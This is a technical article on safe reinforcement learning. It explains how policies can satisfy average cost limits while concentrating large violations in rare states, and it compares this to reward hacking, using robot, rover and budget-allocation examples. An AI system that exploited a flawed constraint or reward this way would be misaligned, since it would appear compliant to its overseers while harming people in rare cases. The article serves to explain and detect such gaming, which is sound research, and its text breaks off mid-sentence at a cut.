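# Learned policies that meet constraints on average while concentrating risk in rare states, and how to detect them

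## Constrained policies, average cost and tail risk

Reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. In safe reinforcement learning, the designers also define a cost, which counts undesirable events such as collisions or excess speed, and set a limit on it. The limit usually applies to the average cost over many runs of the task, so a controller can meet it while doing no harm in most runs and a great deal of harm in a few.

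*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a controller that runs its task 100 times. It incurs no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10, so its mean cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The controller complies with a limit of 25 on the mean, yet one run in ten costs four times the limit. That limit comes from a set of simulated robot tasks in which a run lasts at most 1,000 time steps. In the navigation tasks, each step adds one unit of cost for every type of violation occurring, so a cost of 100 could mean 100 steps spent inside a hazard zone.

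### The constrained decision problem

A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what a controller observes to its action, or to probabilities over actions. In current work it is usually a neural network. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode. At each step t of an episode the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the step yields a reward r_t and a cost c_t that is never negative. The return R is the total reward of the episode and the episodic cost C is the total cost:

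$$R = \sum_t r_t, \qquad C = \sum_t c_t .$$

Both totals vary from one episode to the next because starting conditions differ and the environment, and sometimes the policy, behaves randomly. The budget d is the limit the designers set on cost.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the standard model that joins these pieces: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the distribution of starting states, the reward, and one or more costs with their budgets. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy that solves

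$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d ,$$

where the expectation 𝔼 is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce. The condition on the right is the expected-cost constraint. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies satisfy the constraints. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which presents a training method for neural-network policies, states the same problem with one change: it gives later rewards and costs less weight than earlier ones.

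Why the average? Mostly because it makes the mathematics tractable. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the cost of an episode breaks up into the costs of its steps. Let n(s, a) be the expected number of times per episode that the policy takes action a in state s. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\, c(s,a) ,$$

which is linear in the visit counts n. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) uses this property to turn the whole problem into a linear program, a type of optimisation for which fast general methods exist: the unknowns are the visit counts at each time step, and both the objective and the constraint are weighted sums of them. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves a further convenience for the version with discounted costs. For any policy that consults the history of the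 episode, there is another that looks only at the current state and produces the same visit counts, and therefore the same expected reward and cost. The policy may have to choose its actions at random, but it needs no memory.

Additivity also helps in training, because a cost critic, the learned function that predicts future cost from a state and an action, has the same form as the function that predicts future reward, so the same methods can train it. The mean is also easy to estimate by running the policy and averaging the total cost of each episode. The 90/10 policy's episodic cost has a standard deviation of 30, so the average over 100 independent episodes has a standard error of 3, which is precise enough to tell a mean of 10 from a budget of 25.

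Other kinds of limit lack some of these advantages. A chance constraint caps the probability that an episode goes over budget. Whether one more unit of cost puts an episode over budget depends on how much cost it has already accumulated, so *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) allows the policy to use information about the trajectory so far as well as the current state. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) states that the CMDP is only one way to model a problem with several objectives, and that it is attractive because it is tractable to analyse and compute.

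This simplification loses information about how visits are spread across episodes, because visit counts are averages. A policy that spends 10 steps in a hazard zone in every episode has the same expected count as one that spends 100 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023) point out in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that a constraint on an expected sum guarantees safety only in expectation, and that the mean of a distribution does not generally show what happens in its tails.

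### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures common in finance describe the upper tail of a cost distribution. Both need a level α, the fraction of episodes in the tail, so α = 0.1 refers to the worst 10% of episodes.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost level that episodes exceed with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{\, z : P(C > z) \le \alpha \,\}.$$

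Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced it for choosing investment portfolios, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended it to distributions in which single values carry positive probability, as they do in the 90/10 example. One way to write it is as the average of VaR over all smaller tails:

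$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\, du .$$

In practice the calculation is simple. With 100 test episodes and α = 0.1, one sorts the costs and averages the ten largest. The 90/10 policy gives these values:

| Tail size α | VaR | CVaR | CVaR within the budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 | no |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | no |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50 | no |
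| 0.4 | 0 | 25 | yes, exactly |

VaR at α = 0.1 is zero because exactly 10% of episodes cost more than zero, and the definition allows that many. It would stay at zero if the ten bad episodes cost 200 each instead of 100. The mean would then be 20, still within budget, while CVaR would double to 200. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) write in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that ignoring losses beyond the chosen percentile can create large uncontrolled risks. Their example is the "naked" option, a financial position with a very small chance of an extremely high loss, which VaR may miss.

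CVaR does reflect the size of the bad episodes, but it depends on α. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth contains ten episodes that cost 100 and ten that cost nothing, so the CVaR is 50. For α ≥ 0.1, this policy's CVaR is 10/α, which equals the mean at α = 1. A policy is tail-safe at a given level if its CVaR at that level is no greater than the budget. The 90/10 policy is tail-safe at α = 0.4 but far from it at α = 0.1, the level that Tetteh and Fleming use, so a claim of tail safety means little without its level. Even at α = 0.1, individual episodes can exceed the budget d, as long as the worst tenth average no more than d.

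The common definition of CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond VaR is correct for continuous distributions but fails here. VaR at α = 0.1 is zero and every episode costs at least zero, so that average includes every episode and gives the mean of 10 instead of the correct CVaR of 100. Sarykalin and colleagues explain that when many outcomes tie at the VaR, the average should include only the share of them needed to fill the tail. Their formulas, like those of Tabas and colleagues, index VaR and CVaR by the confidence level, which is one minus the tail probability, so a level of 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1.

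CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean because, at α = 0.1, only a tenth of the test episodes enter it directly. It also gives only the average severity of the worst episodes. Tail concentration, the share of total cost that falls in the worst episodes or in rarely visited states, describes how the risk is distributed. Boundary time is the share of steps a policy spends just inside a limit, and it describes how closely the policy approaches that limit.

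### Constraint gaming

Constraint gaming occurs when a policy meets a constraint as measured but still carries the risk the constraint was meant to prevent. The term does not imply that the policy does this intentionally.

Whether the 90/10 policy is a case of it depends on what the cost measures. If the cost is electricity, ten high-cost runs in a hundred are no worse than the same total spread evenly, and the mean is the right thing to limit. If it is injury to people nearby, the designers presumably wanted to rule out the ten bad runs, and the constraint did not do that. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second kind of application, where one catastrophic failure can outweigh thousands of successful runs. It uses the term "expectation myopia" for the flaw that lets many safe episodes offset a rare disaster.

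Ray and colleagues discuss a related criticism of constrained reinforcement learning, that designers can get a cost function wrong just as they can a reward function, so adding constraints only moves the problem of specifying what they want. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule such as not striking a person should carry over from one task to the next. This answers the criticism when the cost function is wrong. But in the 90/10 example, the cost of every step may be accurate. The problem there comes from averaging over episodes, so a more accurate cost function would not fix it.

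Constraint gaming can arise in two ways, which call for different responses. In the first, exploitation, the rare violations earn reward. Suppose a warehouse robot finds its main aisle clear in 90 of 100 episodes and earns a return of 20 in each. In the other ten, a pallet blocks the aisle. The robot can wait, for a return of 12 and a cost of 0, or squeeze past the workers in a side passage, for a return of 18 and a cost of 100. Over all 100 episodes, waiting gives a mean return of 19.2 and a mean cost of 0, while squeezing past gives a mean return of 19.8 and a mean cost of 10. If the budget for mean cost is 25, squeezing past is the better solution to the standard problem, and a training method that works as intended will find it.

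When the rare violations are accidental, they bring no extra return. Suppose instead that the floor is wet in ten of the 100 episodes, and in each of these the robot slides into the shelving, incurring a cost of 100 and earning a return of 12. Braking earlier would have earned 18 at no cost. An optimal policy for the standard problem would brake earlier, but the learned policy may not, perhaps because wet floors were uncommon in training. Its mean cost of 10 is below the budget, so the constraint adds no pressure to correct it.

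The blocked aisle and the wet floor are both rare states, meaning states or starting conditions that the policy meets in a small share of episodes. The two robots have identical cost distributions, with the same mean, VaR and CVaR, so statistics of cost alone cannot distinguish exploitation from accident. Distinguishing them requires comparing the policy's expected return in the rare state with the return a safer action would have earned there. Comparing the returns of costly and ordinary episodes is not enough, because the robot that squeezes past the workers earns less in those episodes than in ordinary ones (18 against 20). A robot that drives fast on wet floors and sometimes crashes is therefore exploiting the constraint if the speed raises its expected return there, even though the crashes themselves earn nothing.

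Reward hacking is the better-known relative of constraint gaming. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider a proxy reward, which the designers optimise, and a true reward, which they care about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') ,$$

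where J is the expected return under each reward. In their example a household robot should clean three rooms of equal value, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both measures. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 in truth, so a switch to the attic improves the proxy and makes the real outcome worse. The definition is strict: over the set of all policies that may randomise, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy visits. Hacking then means, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, that the policy which is best by the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward.

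A similar reversal can occur between mean cost and tail cost. A policy that costs 20 in every episode has a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 20 at any level. The 90/10 policy is safer by mean cost (10 against 20) but five times worse by CVaR at α = 0.1. Constraint gaming differs from reward hacking in that it exploits a flawed constraint rather than a flawed objective, so it can occur even when the reward is exactly what the designers want. Optimisation also pushes a proxy reward upwards without limit, but pushes cost down only as far as the budget. Below that point, a policy gains nothing from being safer and may gain reward by using the remaining budget.

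## How an average constraint leaves room for rare, large violations

A limit on mean cost does restrict how often large costs occur. Suppose a share p of episodes costs at least k times the budget d. Those episodes alone add at least p × kd to the mean, and the others cannot subtract anything because cost is never negative. If the mean is at most d, then p is at most 1/k. This is Markov's inequality:

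$$P(C \ge kd) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{kd} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}.$$

A policy reaches this limit when it costs exactly kd in a share 1/k of episodes and nothing in the rest. With a budget of 25, the constraint therefore tolerates any one of these patterns:

| Multiple of the budget, k | Cost of a bad episode | Largest share of bad episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50% |
| 4 | 100 | 25% |
| 10 | 250 | 10% |
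| 40 | 1,000 | 2.5% |

The last row shows the physical maximum in the speed-limited robot tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use. Each step costs one if the robot exceeds its speed threshold and zero otherwise, so a 1,000-step episode can cost at most 1,000. A robot could exceed the threshold on every step of one episode in 40 and still meet the average constraint. Each of the 90/10 policy's ten bad episodes costs 100, but could cost 250 without violating the constraint.

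The same reasoning bounds CVaR. The worst fraction α of episodes contributes α × CVaR to the mean, and this contribution cannot exceed the whole mean:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du \;\le\; \int_0^{1} \mathrm{VaR}_u(C)\,du = \mathbb{E}[C] \le d ,$$

so CVaR at level α is at most d/α. For d = 25 and α = 0.1 that is 250. At α = 0.01 the formula gives 2,500, which no policy can reach in a task where an episode costs at most 1,000.

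*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) derives a version of this bound for when a learned model predicts the cost distribution. If the model's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, a limit d on the predicted mean guarantees only that the true CVaR is at most (d + δ)/α. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, an error of δ = 5 raises the bound from 250 to 300.

Training methods that discount later costs leave more room for large violations. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a cost at step 500 is weighted by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so a policy can violate heavily late in an episode while barely affecting the constrained quantity. Averaging also hides variation between the steps of one episode. A policy can satisfy a cumulative budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for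 Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

### Why nonlinear policies have more room

These bounds hold for any policy, but some kinds of policy cannot come near them. Consider a system with a single state variable x, such as a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t ,$$

where u is the control action and w is Gaussian noise. A linear policy sets u = −Kx, with the same factor K everywhere. The next state is then (a − bK)x + w. If x is Gaussian, this is a multiple of one Gaussian variable plus another independent one, so it is Gaussian too.

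Suppose a step in state x has cost x², and the mean cost is limited to V. If x has mean zero, this limits its variance to V. If x is also Gaussian, its variance determines the whole distribution, so the limit on the mean cost also controls the tail. When the variance is V, x lies more than three standard deviations from zero on 0.27% of steps, and more than four on about 0.006%.

Control engineers have handled probabilistic constraints by assuming linear dynamics and Gaussian inputs. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe earlier work that did this for a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where the tank level and the concentrations had to stay within set intervals with a given probability. These assumptions turned the problem into a nonlinear program that a standard technique could solve. Geibel and Wysotzki's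 own learning algorithm makes neither assumption, so it applies more widely but cannot infer the tail of a distribution from its variance.

A nonlinear policy can correct small deviations firmly and leave some larger ones alone, or even push the state outwards in particular regions. The state then need not be Gaussian, and the same limit on variance guarantees much less. Applying Markov's inequality to x² gives Chebyshev's inequality:

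$$P(|x| \ge 3\sqrt{V}) = P(x^2 \ge 9V) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 11.1\% .$$

This is about 41 times the Gaussian figure. At four standard deviations the guarantee is 1/16, nearly 1,000 times the Gaussian figure. One distribution reaches the bound of 1/9 exactly:

| Value of x | Probability |
|---|---|
| −3√V | 1/18 |
| 0 | 8/9 |
| +3√V | 1/18 |

Its variance is (1/9) × 9V = V, so it satisfies the constraint.

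The dynamics may not allow this distribution. In the system above, new noise enters at every step, so x can't be limited to three exact values, but a policy can partly approximate the distribution. Suppose V = 1, the noise has a variance of 0.1, and the actuator is strong enough to aim the next state anywhere. A policy that aims for zero on 92.2% of steps and for +3.4 or −3.4, equally often, on the other 7.8% has a variance of 1. It exceeds three standard deviations on about 7% of steps, roughly 26 times as often as a linear policy of equal variance. If the noise accounts for half the permitted variance, a similar policy that aims for ±3.5 on 4.1% of steps still exceeds three standard deviations on 3.1% of steps. A weak actuator would further narrow the gap between such a policy and the linear one, and there would be no gap if the noise used up the entire variance limit.

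Whether a policy makes rare, large violations also depends on the reward. When the reward falls with the square of the state and the square of the action, a linear policy is optimal for a linear system. This is a standard result in control theory, and it still holds when a multiple of x² is added to the objective, so a neural network policy would do no better. Large excursions become worthwhile only when the reward has some other shape, for instance when it includes a bonus for reaching a distant region. Imperfect training can also produce large excursions that bring no benefit.

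A nonlinear controller can still be safe. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) trained a neural network to help regulate the frequency of a simulated electricity grid with linear dynamics. They computed a region of states in which a linear controller could keep the system indefinitely, despite any disturbance within a known bound. They then mapped each network output to an action that would keep the next state inside that region. The resulting controller cost less to operate than safe linear feedback and carried the same guarantee. The constraint applied to every state, so the network could not offset violations in some states with safe behavior in others. The guarantee depends on disturbances staying within the bound, so it does not cover Gaussian noise, which is unbounded.

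### How an optimiser spends the budget

Optimisation under an average constraint resembles shopping with a fixed sum of money. Suppose that each episode presents one state s, with probability p_s, and that the policy chooses there between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action gains extra reward g_s and costs c_s. If the policy takes the risk with probability q_s, the problem is

$$\max_{0 \le q_s \le 1} \; \sum_s p_s\, q_s\, g_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s p_s\, q_s\, c_s \le d .$$

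Taking the risk in state s yields p_s g_s / (p_s c_s) = g_s / c_s units of reward per unit of budget. The best policy ranks the states by this ratio and takes the risk in the highest-ranked ones until the budget runs out. Because the probability p_s cancels, a state's rarity does not affect its rank, but it does reduce how much of the budget the risk uses. An action with c_s = 100 taken in one episode out of 100 uses no more of the budget than an action with c_s = 1 taken in every episode.

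*Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) uses the same ranking to allocate a treatment among people. It orders them by estimated gain per unit of cost and selects from the top for as long as the budget allows. This rule can fall somewhat short of the optimum because nobody can receive a fraction of a treatment. It is exactly optimal for the problem above, since a policy can take a risk with any probability between zero and one.

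The following constructed example has three states and a budget of d = 1:

| State | Probability | Gain from risk | Cost of risk | Gain per unit of cost | Mean cost if always taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Occasional | 0.09 | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Rarest | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rarest state ranks first, and taking the risk there uses the entire budget. The optimal policy is therefore safe in 99% of episodes and incurs a cost of 100 in the other 1%. Its mean gain is 0.01 × 100 = 1.0, and its mean cost is exactly 1.

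A less flexible policy, which must take the risk equally often in all states, could do so in 1/3.7, or 27%, of episodes. Its mean gain would be 2.44/3.7, or about 0.66. A policy with the freedom to choose by state, but with a ban on risk in the rarest one, would take the risk in every occasional episode and in 5.6% of common ones, for a mean gain of 0.59. All three have the same mean cost:

| Policy | Mean gain | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR at α = 0.01 |
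|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only in the rarest state | 1.00 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Risk equally often in all states | 0.66 | 1 | 6.6 | 34 |
| No risk in the rarest state | 0.59 | 1 | 9.2 | 10 |

The first policy reaches the bound d/α at both levels. At α = 0.1 it looks only slightly worse than the third, because the worst tenth of its episodes contains nine zero-cost episodes for every costly one. The difference between a worst cost of 100 and a worst cost of 10 is clear only at α = 0.01.

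The result depends heavily on the gain in the rarest state. If that gain is 10 instead of 100, the state's ratio falls to 0.1, the lowest of the three, and the best policy becomes the one in the last row of the table, which never takes the risk in the rarest state. With a gain above 60, the rarest state receives the whole budget. Between 50 and 60 it receives the tenth that the occasional state leaves over, and below 50 it receives nothing. An average constraint allows a policy to concentrate its risk but does not force it to, so any claim that a policy will do so needs some evidence that rare risks bring large gains relative to the budget they use.

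That condition applies only when states compete for the budget. When the budget is large enough to cover every risk that increases return, the policy should take all of them, however low their ratio of gain to cost. When the robot meets a blocked aisle, taking the side passage gains 6 units of return at a cost of 100, a ratio of 0.06. The robot takes it anyway because its mean cost stays within the budget.

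Where states do compete, an optimal policy uses the whole budget. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this for problems with finitely many states and actions. If every policy that maximises reward without the constraint would break it, then every policy that is optimal under the constraint has a mean cost exactly equal to the limit, d. The proof mixes the visit counts of a policy below the budget with those of an unconstrained optimum. Giving the unconstrained optimum a small enough share raises the reward and keeps the mean cost within the limit, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

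Fan and colleagues add that the result extends to a neural-network policy only if the network can represent a policy as good as the true optimum. Their training method still applies the idea by pushing the mean cost up towards the limit whenever it falls below. It earned more reward than the comparison methods on a standard simulated navigation task. A mean cost close to the limit is thus a sign of successful optimisation, but it does not show which states the cost comes from.

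Many training methods reach such an allocation through a Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on cost in the training objective. For a given λ, the policy takes the risk wherever g_s > λc_s, meaning the gain per unit of cost exceeds λ. In the three-state example, when λ is 0.55, the policy takes the risk in the two rarer states. The mean cost is then 1.9, which is over budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.6, the policy takes the risk only in the rarest state, the mean cost drops to 1, and λ stops rising. Tetteh and Fleming note that this adjustment depends only on the gap between the mean cost and the budget. Two policies with the same mean cost therefore produce the same adjustment, even if one spreads its cost evenly and the other concentrates it.

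Errors in the cost critic can concentrate risk in rare states even when the exact solution would not. *BCPPO* (2026), which presents a training method that penalises disagreement among several critics, observes that rare events leave little data on the costs of some states and actions. In the version of the example where the rarest state offers a gain of only 10, a critic trained on few such episodes might predict a cost of 10 there instead of 100. The apparent ratio would then be 1.0, the highest of the three. If training adjusts λ using measured costs, λ would again settle just above 0.6, and the policy would take the risk only in the rarest state. Measured mean cost would be 1, exactly on budget, but the mean gain would be 0.1 instead of the 0.59 a correct critic would have led to, because adjusting λ corrects the total cost but not the choice of states in which the policy takes the risk.

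### Costs that ignore severity

Unlike the costs discussed so far, many benchmark costs don't reflect how bad each violation is. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, the cost only counts violations, and in the speed-limited tasks a robot slightly over the threshold incurs the same cost as one at twice the threshold.

Suppose the true harms in the three-state example are still 2, 10 and 100, but the measured cost is 1 for any risky action. The budget then limits how often the policy can take risks. For example, d = 0.1 allows an average of one risky action in ten episodes. The gains per unit of measured cost become 1, 6 and 100, so the best policy takes the risk in every occasional and every rarest episode, which uses the whole budget (0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1). Mean harm is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, and more than half of it comes from the rarest state, which occurs in one episode in 100.

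Lowering the gain in the rarest state to 10 no longer helps. Under the accurate cost, the optimal policy took the most harmful action only if it gained more than 50. With the count, a gain of just over 1 is enough, because the action competes for the last hundredth of the budget with the risk in the common state, which gains 1. When the cost ignores severity, the most harmful actions use little of the budget relative to the harm they do, and they use the least where they are rare, because they add little to the count.

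The speed-limited tasks show the same effect within an episode. A robot with a budget of 25 may exceed the speed threshold on 25 of 1,000 steps. Each of those steps counts the same however far the robot exceeds the threshold, so if reward grows with speed, it has no reason to keep the excess small. Only the robot's motors, the need to stay upright, and the time it takes to speed up and slow down limit the excess.

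Using a count still has advantages. Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as an explosion in a chemical plant. They assign a cost of 1 to any episode that ends in an error state and 0 to the rest, so the expected cost equals this probability. Designers can then set a limit that is easy to interpret without putting a price on an explosion, which Geibel and Wysotzki consider inappropriate when human lives are at stake. The definition works well if all error states are about equally bad.

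An episodic cost that can only be 0 or 1 also removes one weakness of an average, because its mean determines its whole distribution. Two policies with the same mean cost therefore have the same VaR and CVaR, even if one causes more severe violations. No statistic of the measured cost, including the tail statistics, can detect that difference, and neither can replacing the mean with a stricter limit on the same count.

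### Why optimal policies switch between safe and risky behaviour

In the three-state example, the best policy took the risk always or never in nearly every state. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved that this pattern is general for systems with finitely many states that run indefinitely under a single limit on long-run average cost. If any policy can keep the average cost strictly below the limit, some optimal policy is either deterministic, taking one fixed action in each state, or a mixture of two deterministic policies, in which the controller tosses a biased coin at every step to decide which to follow. In a note added in proof, they showed that some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic in all the others.

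In their argument, the average cost of the best policy falls or stays the same as the Lagrange multiplier λ rises. It may jump from above the budget to below it at a single value of λ. At that value, one policy above the budget and one below it are both optimal for the weighted objective, and some mixture of the two meets the budget exactly. In the example with a gain of 10 in the rarest state, the jump happens at λ = 0.5. One policy takes the risk only in the occasional state and has a mean cost of 0.9. The other also takes it in the common state and has a mean cost of 2.7. A mixture that takes it in 5.6% of common-state episodes has a mean cost of 1.

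The linear program over visit counts gives a shorter explanation. It has one equation per state, which sets visits in equal to visits out, and one row for the budget. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more nonzero unknowns than rows. In that solution, every visited state needs at least one action with a nonzero count. This leaves at most one extra nonzero count, so at most one state can have two such actions.

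Similar results hold for related problems. According to *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states when there are K limits on long-run average cost. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints on discounted totals, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) gives a corresponding bound on the number of randomised actions for problems of fixed length, such as episodes.

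Robots usually have continuous state spaces, where a policy may not need to randomise in even one state. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) shows that deterministic optimal policies exist in a class of problems where no single next state has positive probability. A policy can take a risk always in one half of a region and never in the other, instead of half the time throughout the region.

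The theory therefore suggests policies that switch abruptly from safe to risky behaviour when the state crosses some boundary. A linear policy cannot do this, but a neural network can approximate it closely. The results show only that at least one optimal policy has this form, so others may randomise more, and a trained network may be far from optimal. To the extent that a network does come close to such a policy, its behaviour in common states is poor evidence about its behaviour in rare ones. However, if a policy takes a risk every time it meets a certain state, the first test that reaches that state will detect it.

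Under an average constraint, the best policy can depend on how often each state occurs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns +1 on the score to be maximised and −1 on a second score, whose average must not fall below zero. Staying on the right earns +1 on both, and staying on the left earns nothing. If 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy stays there a third of the time, but if 80% do, it must stay there three quarters of the time.

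Concentrating risk in a rare state makes this dependence worse, because a small error in that state's estimated frequency can push the policy over even its average limit. If the rarest state in the three-state example occurs in 2% of episodes instead of 1%, the policy that takes the risk only there has a mean cost of 2, twice its budget. The policy that takes the risk equally often in every state goes from 1 to about 1.26, if the extra episodes replace episodes in the common state. The policy that avoids the risk in the rarest state stays at 1.

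A policy can also concentrate cost without any rare state, depending on when it randomises. Suppose each of 1,000 steps offers a risky action with a cost of 1, and the budget is 25. A policy that takes the risk independently with probability 2.5% on each step has a mean cost of 25 and a CVaR of about 34 at α = 0.1. A policy that randomises once per episode, taking the risk on all 1,000 steps with probability 2.5% and on none otherwise, has the same mean and the same expected visit counts, but its CVaR is 250. Alternating between policies over time raises the same issue. *Time-sharing policies for controlled Markov chains* proves that such policies can be optimal under average-cost criteria, so a controller can satisfy its constraint by following a safe rule for long stretches and a dangerous one for short stretches.

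Training can produce such a mixture. Primal-dual methods update the policy and the multiplier in turn, generating a long sequence of policies. The standard theory often guarantees compliance only for a policy drawn at random from that sequence. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that any single policy in the sequence may violate the constraint significantly. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) similarly criticizes guarantees that add up violations with their signs, because an overly cautious training episode can then cancel an unsafe one, and notes that basic primal-dual training may oscillate. Developers normally deploy one policy from the end of training. If training was still swinging between cautious and risky behaviour, a guarantee about the average of the sequence does not cover that policy.

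## How a policy can violate its limit after bad luck and still comply on average

In the budget-allocation examples above, the policy made one choice per episode. In most tasks a controller makes many, and what it learns along the way changes the cost it should expect from the rest of the episode. An expected-cost constraint does not adjust for this, because it applies once, at the start, to an average over all possible outcomes. Low costs on lucky branches can therefore offset high costs on unlucky ones, even after the controller knows which branch it is on. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), for example, places its cost limit only on the distribution of initial states.

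### The rover in the cave

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but may be rocky. Driving over rocks damages the wheels and incurs a cost of 10. The expected total cost must not exceed 5. The rover cannot observe the terrain directly, so it works from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. At first its belief gives tunnel A an even chance of being rocky. It then receives an observation that is correct 80% of the time.

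If the observation indicates rocks, the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it indicates clear ground, the expected cost falls to 2. Each observation has probability 0.5, so a policy that always takes tunnel A has a mean cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which equals the limit. In a simplified version of the problem, this policy earns a reward of 12. A policy that commits to tunnel B at the start also has a mean cost of 5 but earns only 10, so always taking tunnel A is optimal.

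In half of all episodes, the rover enters tunnel A even though it believes the expected cost is 8. It has used none of its budget of 5 and could still switch to the other tunnel at an expected cost within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. It is a clear case of exploitation because the rover's beliefs are correct, the planner has solved the stated problem exactly, and the violation earns reward, since any policy that turns away after the warning earns less than 12 on average.

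The warning in this example is common, but a rarer one would permit a larger violation. Suppose it occurs with probability p and the expected cost without it is still 2. The constraint then allows an expected cost after the warning of up to

$$\frac{5 - 2(1-p)}{p} .$$

| Probability of the warning | Expected cost allowed after it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 302 |

### Bellman's principle under a constraint

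Planning methods for problems without constraints rely on Bellman's principle of optimality. It states that an optimal policy for a problem that starts in one state is also optimal for the problem that starts in any state it can reach. In symbols, the best achievable total reward V* from a state s satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \{\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] \,\},$$

where s′ is the next state. A planner can therefore work backwards, solving each later situation on its own and using the results to choose earlier actions.

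This procedure fails under the average constraint because the planner cannot solve the two branches separately. Whether the rover may enter tunnel A after a rocky observation depends on what it would have done after a clear one. If the expected cost on the clear branch were 3 instead of 2, the mean would be 5.5, and entering tunnel A on the rocky branch would violate the limit even though nothing on that branch had changed.

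Requiring policies to be deterministic does not solve the problem. The policy that always takes tunnel A is already deterministic, and the problem comes from averaging over observations, which the environment randomises. Randomising between policies is just another way to produce the same result.

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Moshe Haviv published in 1996, in which the limit makes a policy too cautious. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Half the time, chance sends it to a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever the policy does. In the other half, the policy can choose an option that earns 20 per step and spends 10% of the time in bad states. That option is within the limit on its own, but it would raise the overall average to 15%. To keep the average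 at 12.5%, the policy can spend at most 5% of its time in bad states in this half, so it must choose an option that earns only 10 per step.

Chong and colleagues add an example in which the limit becomes far too loose. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average, and has a small chance ε of winning a lottery. Without a win, the best permitted choice leaves the person broke 20% of the time. The unused 10 percentage points pass to the winning branch, where the limit becomes

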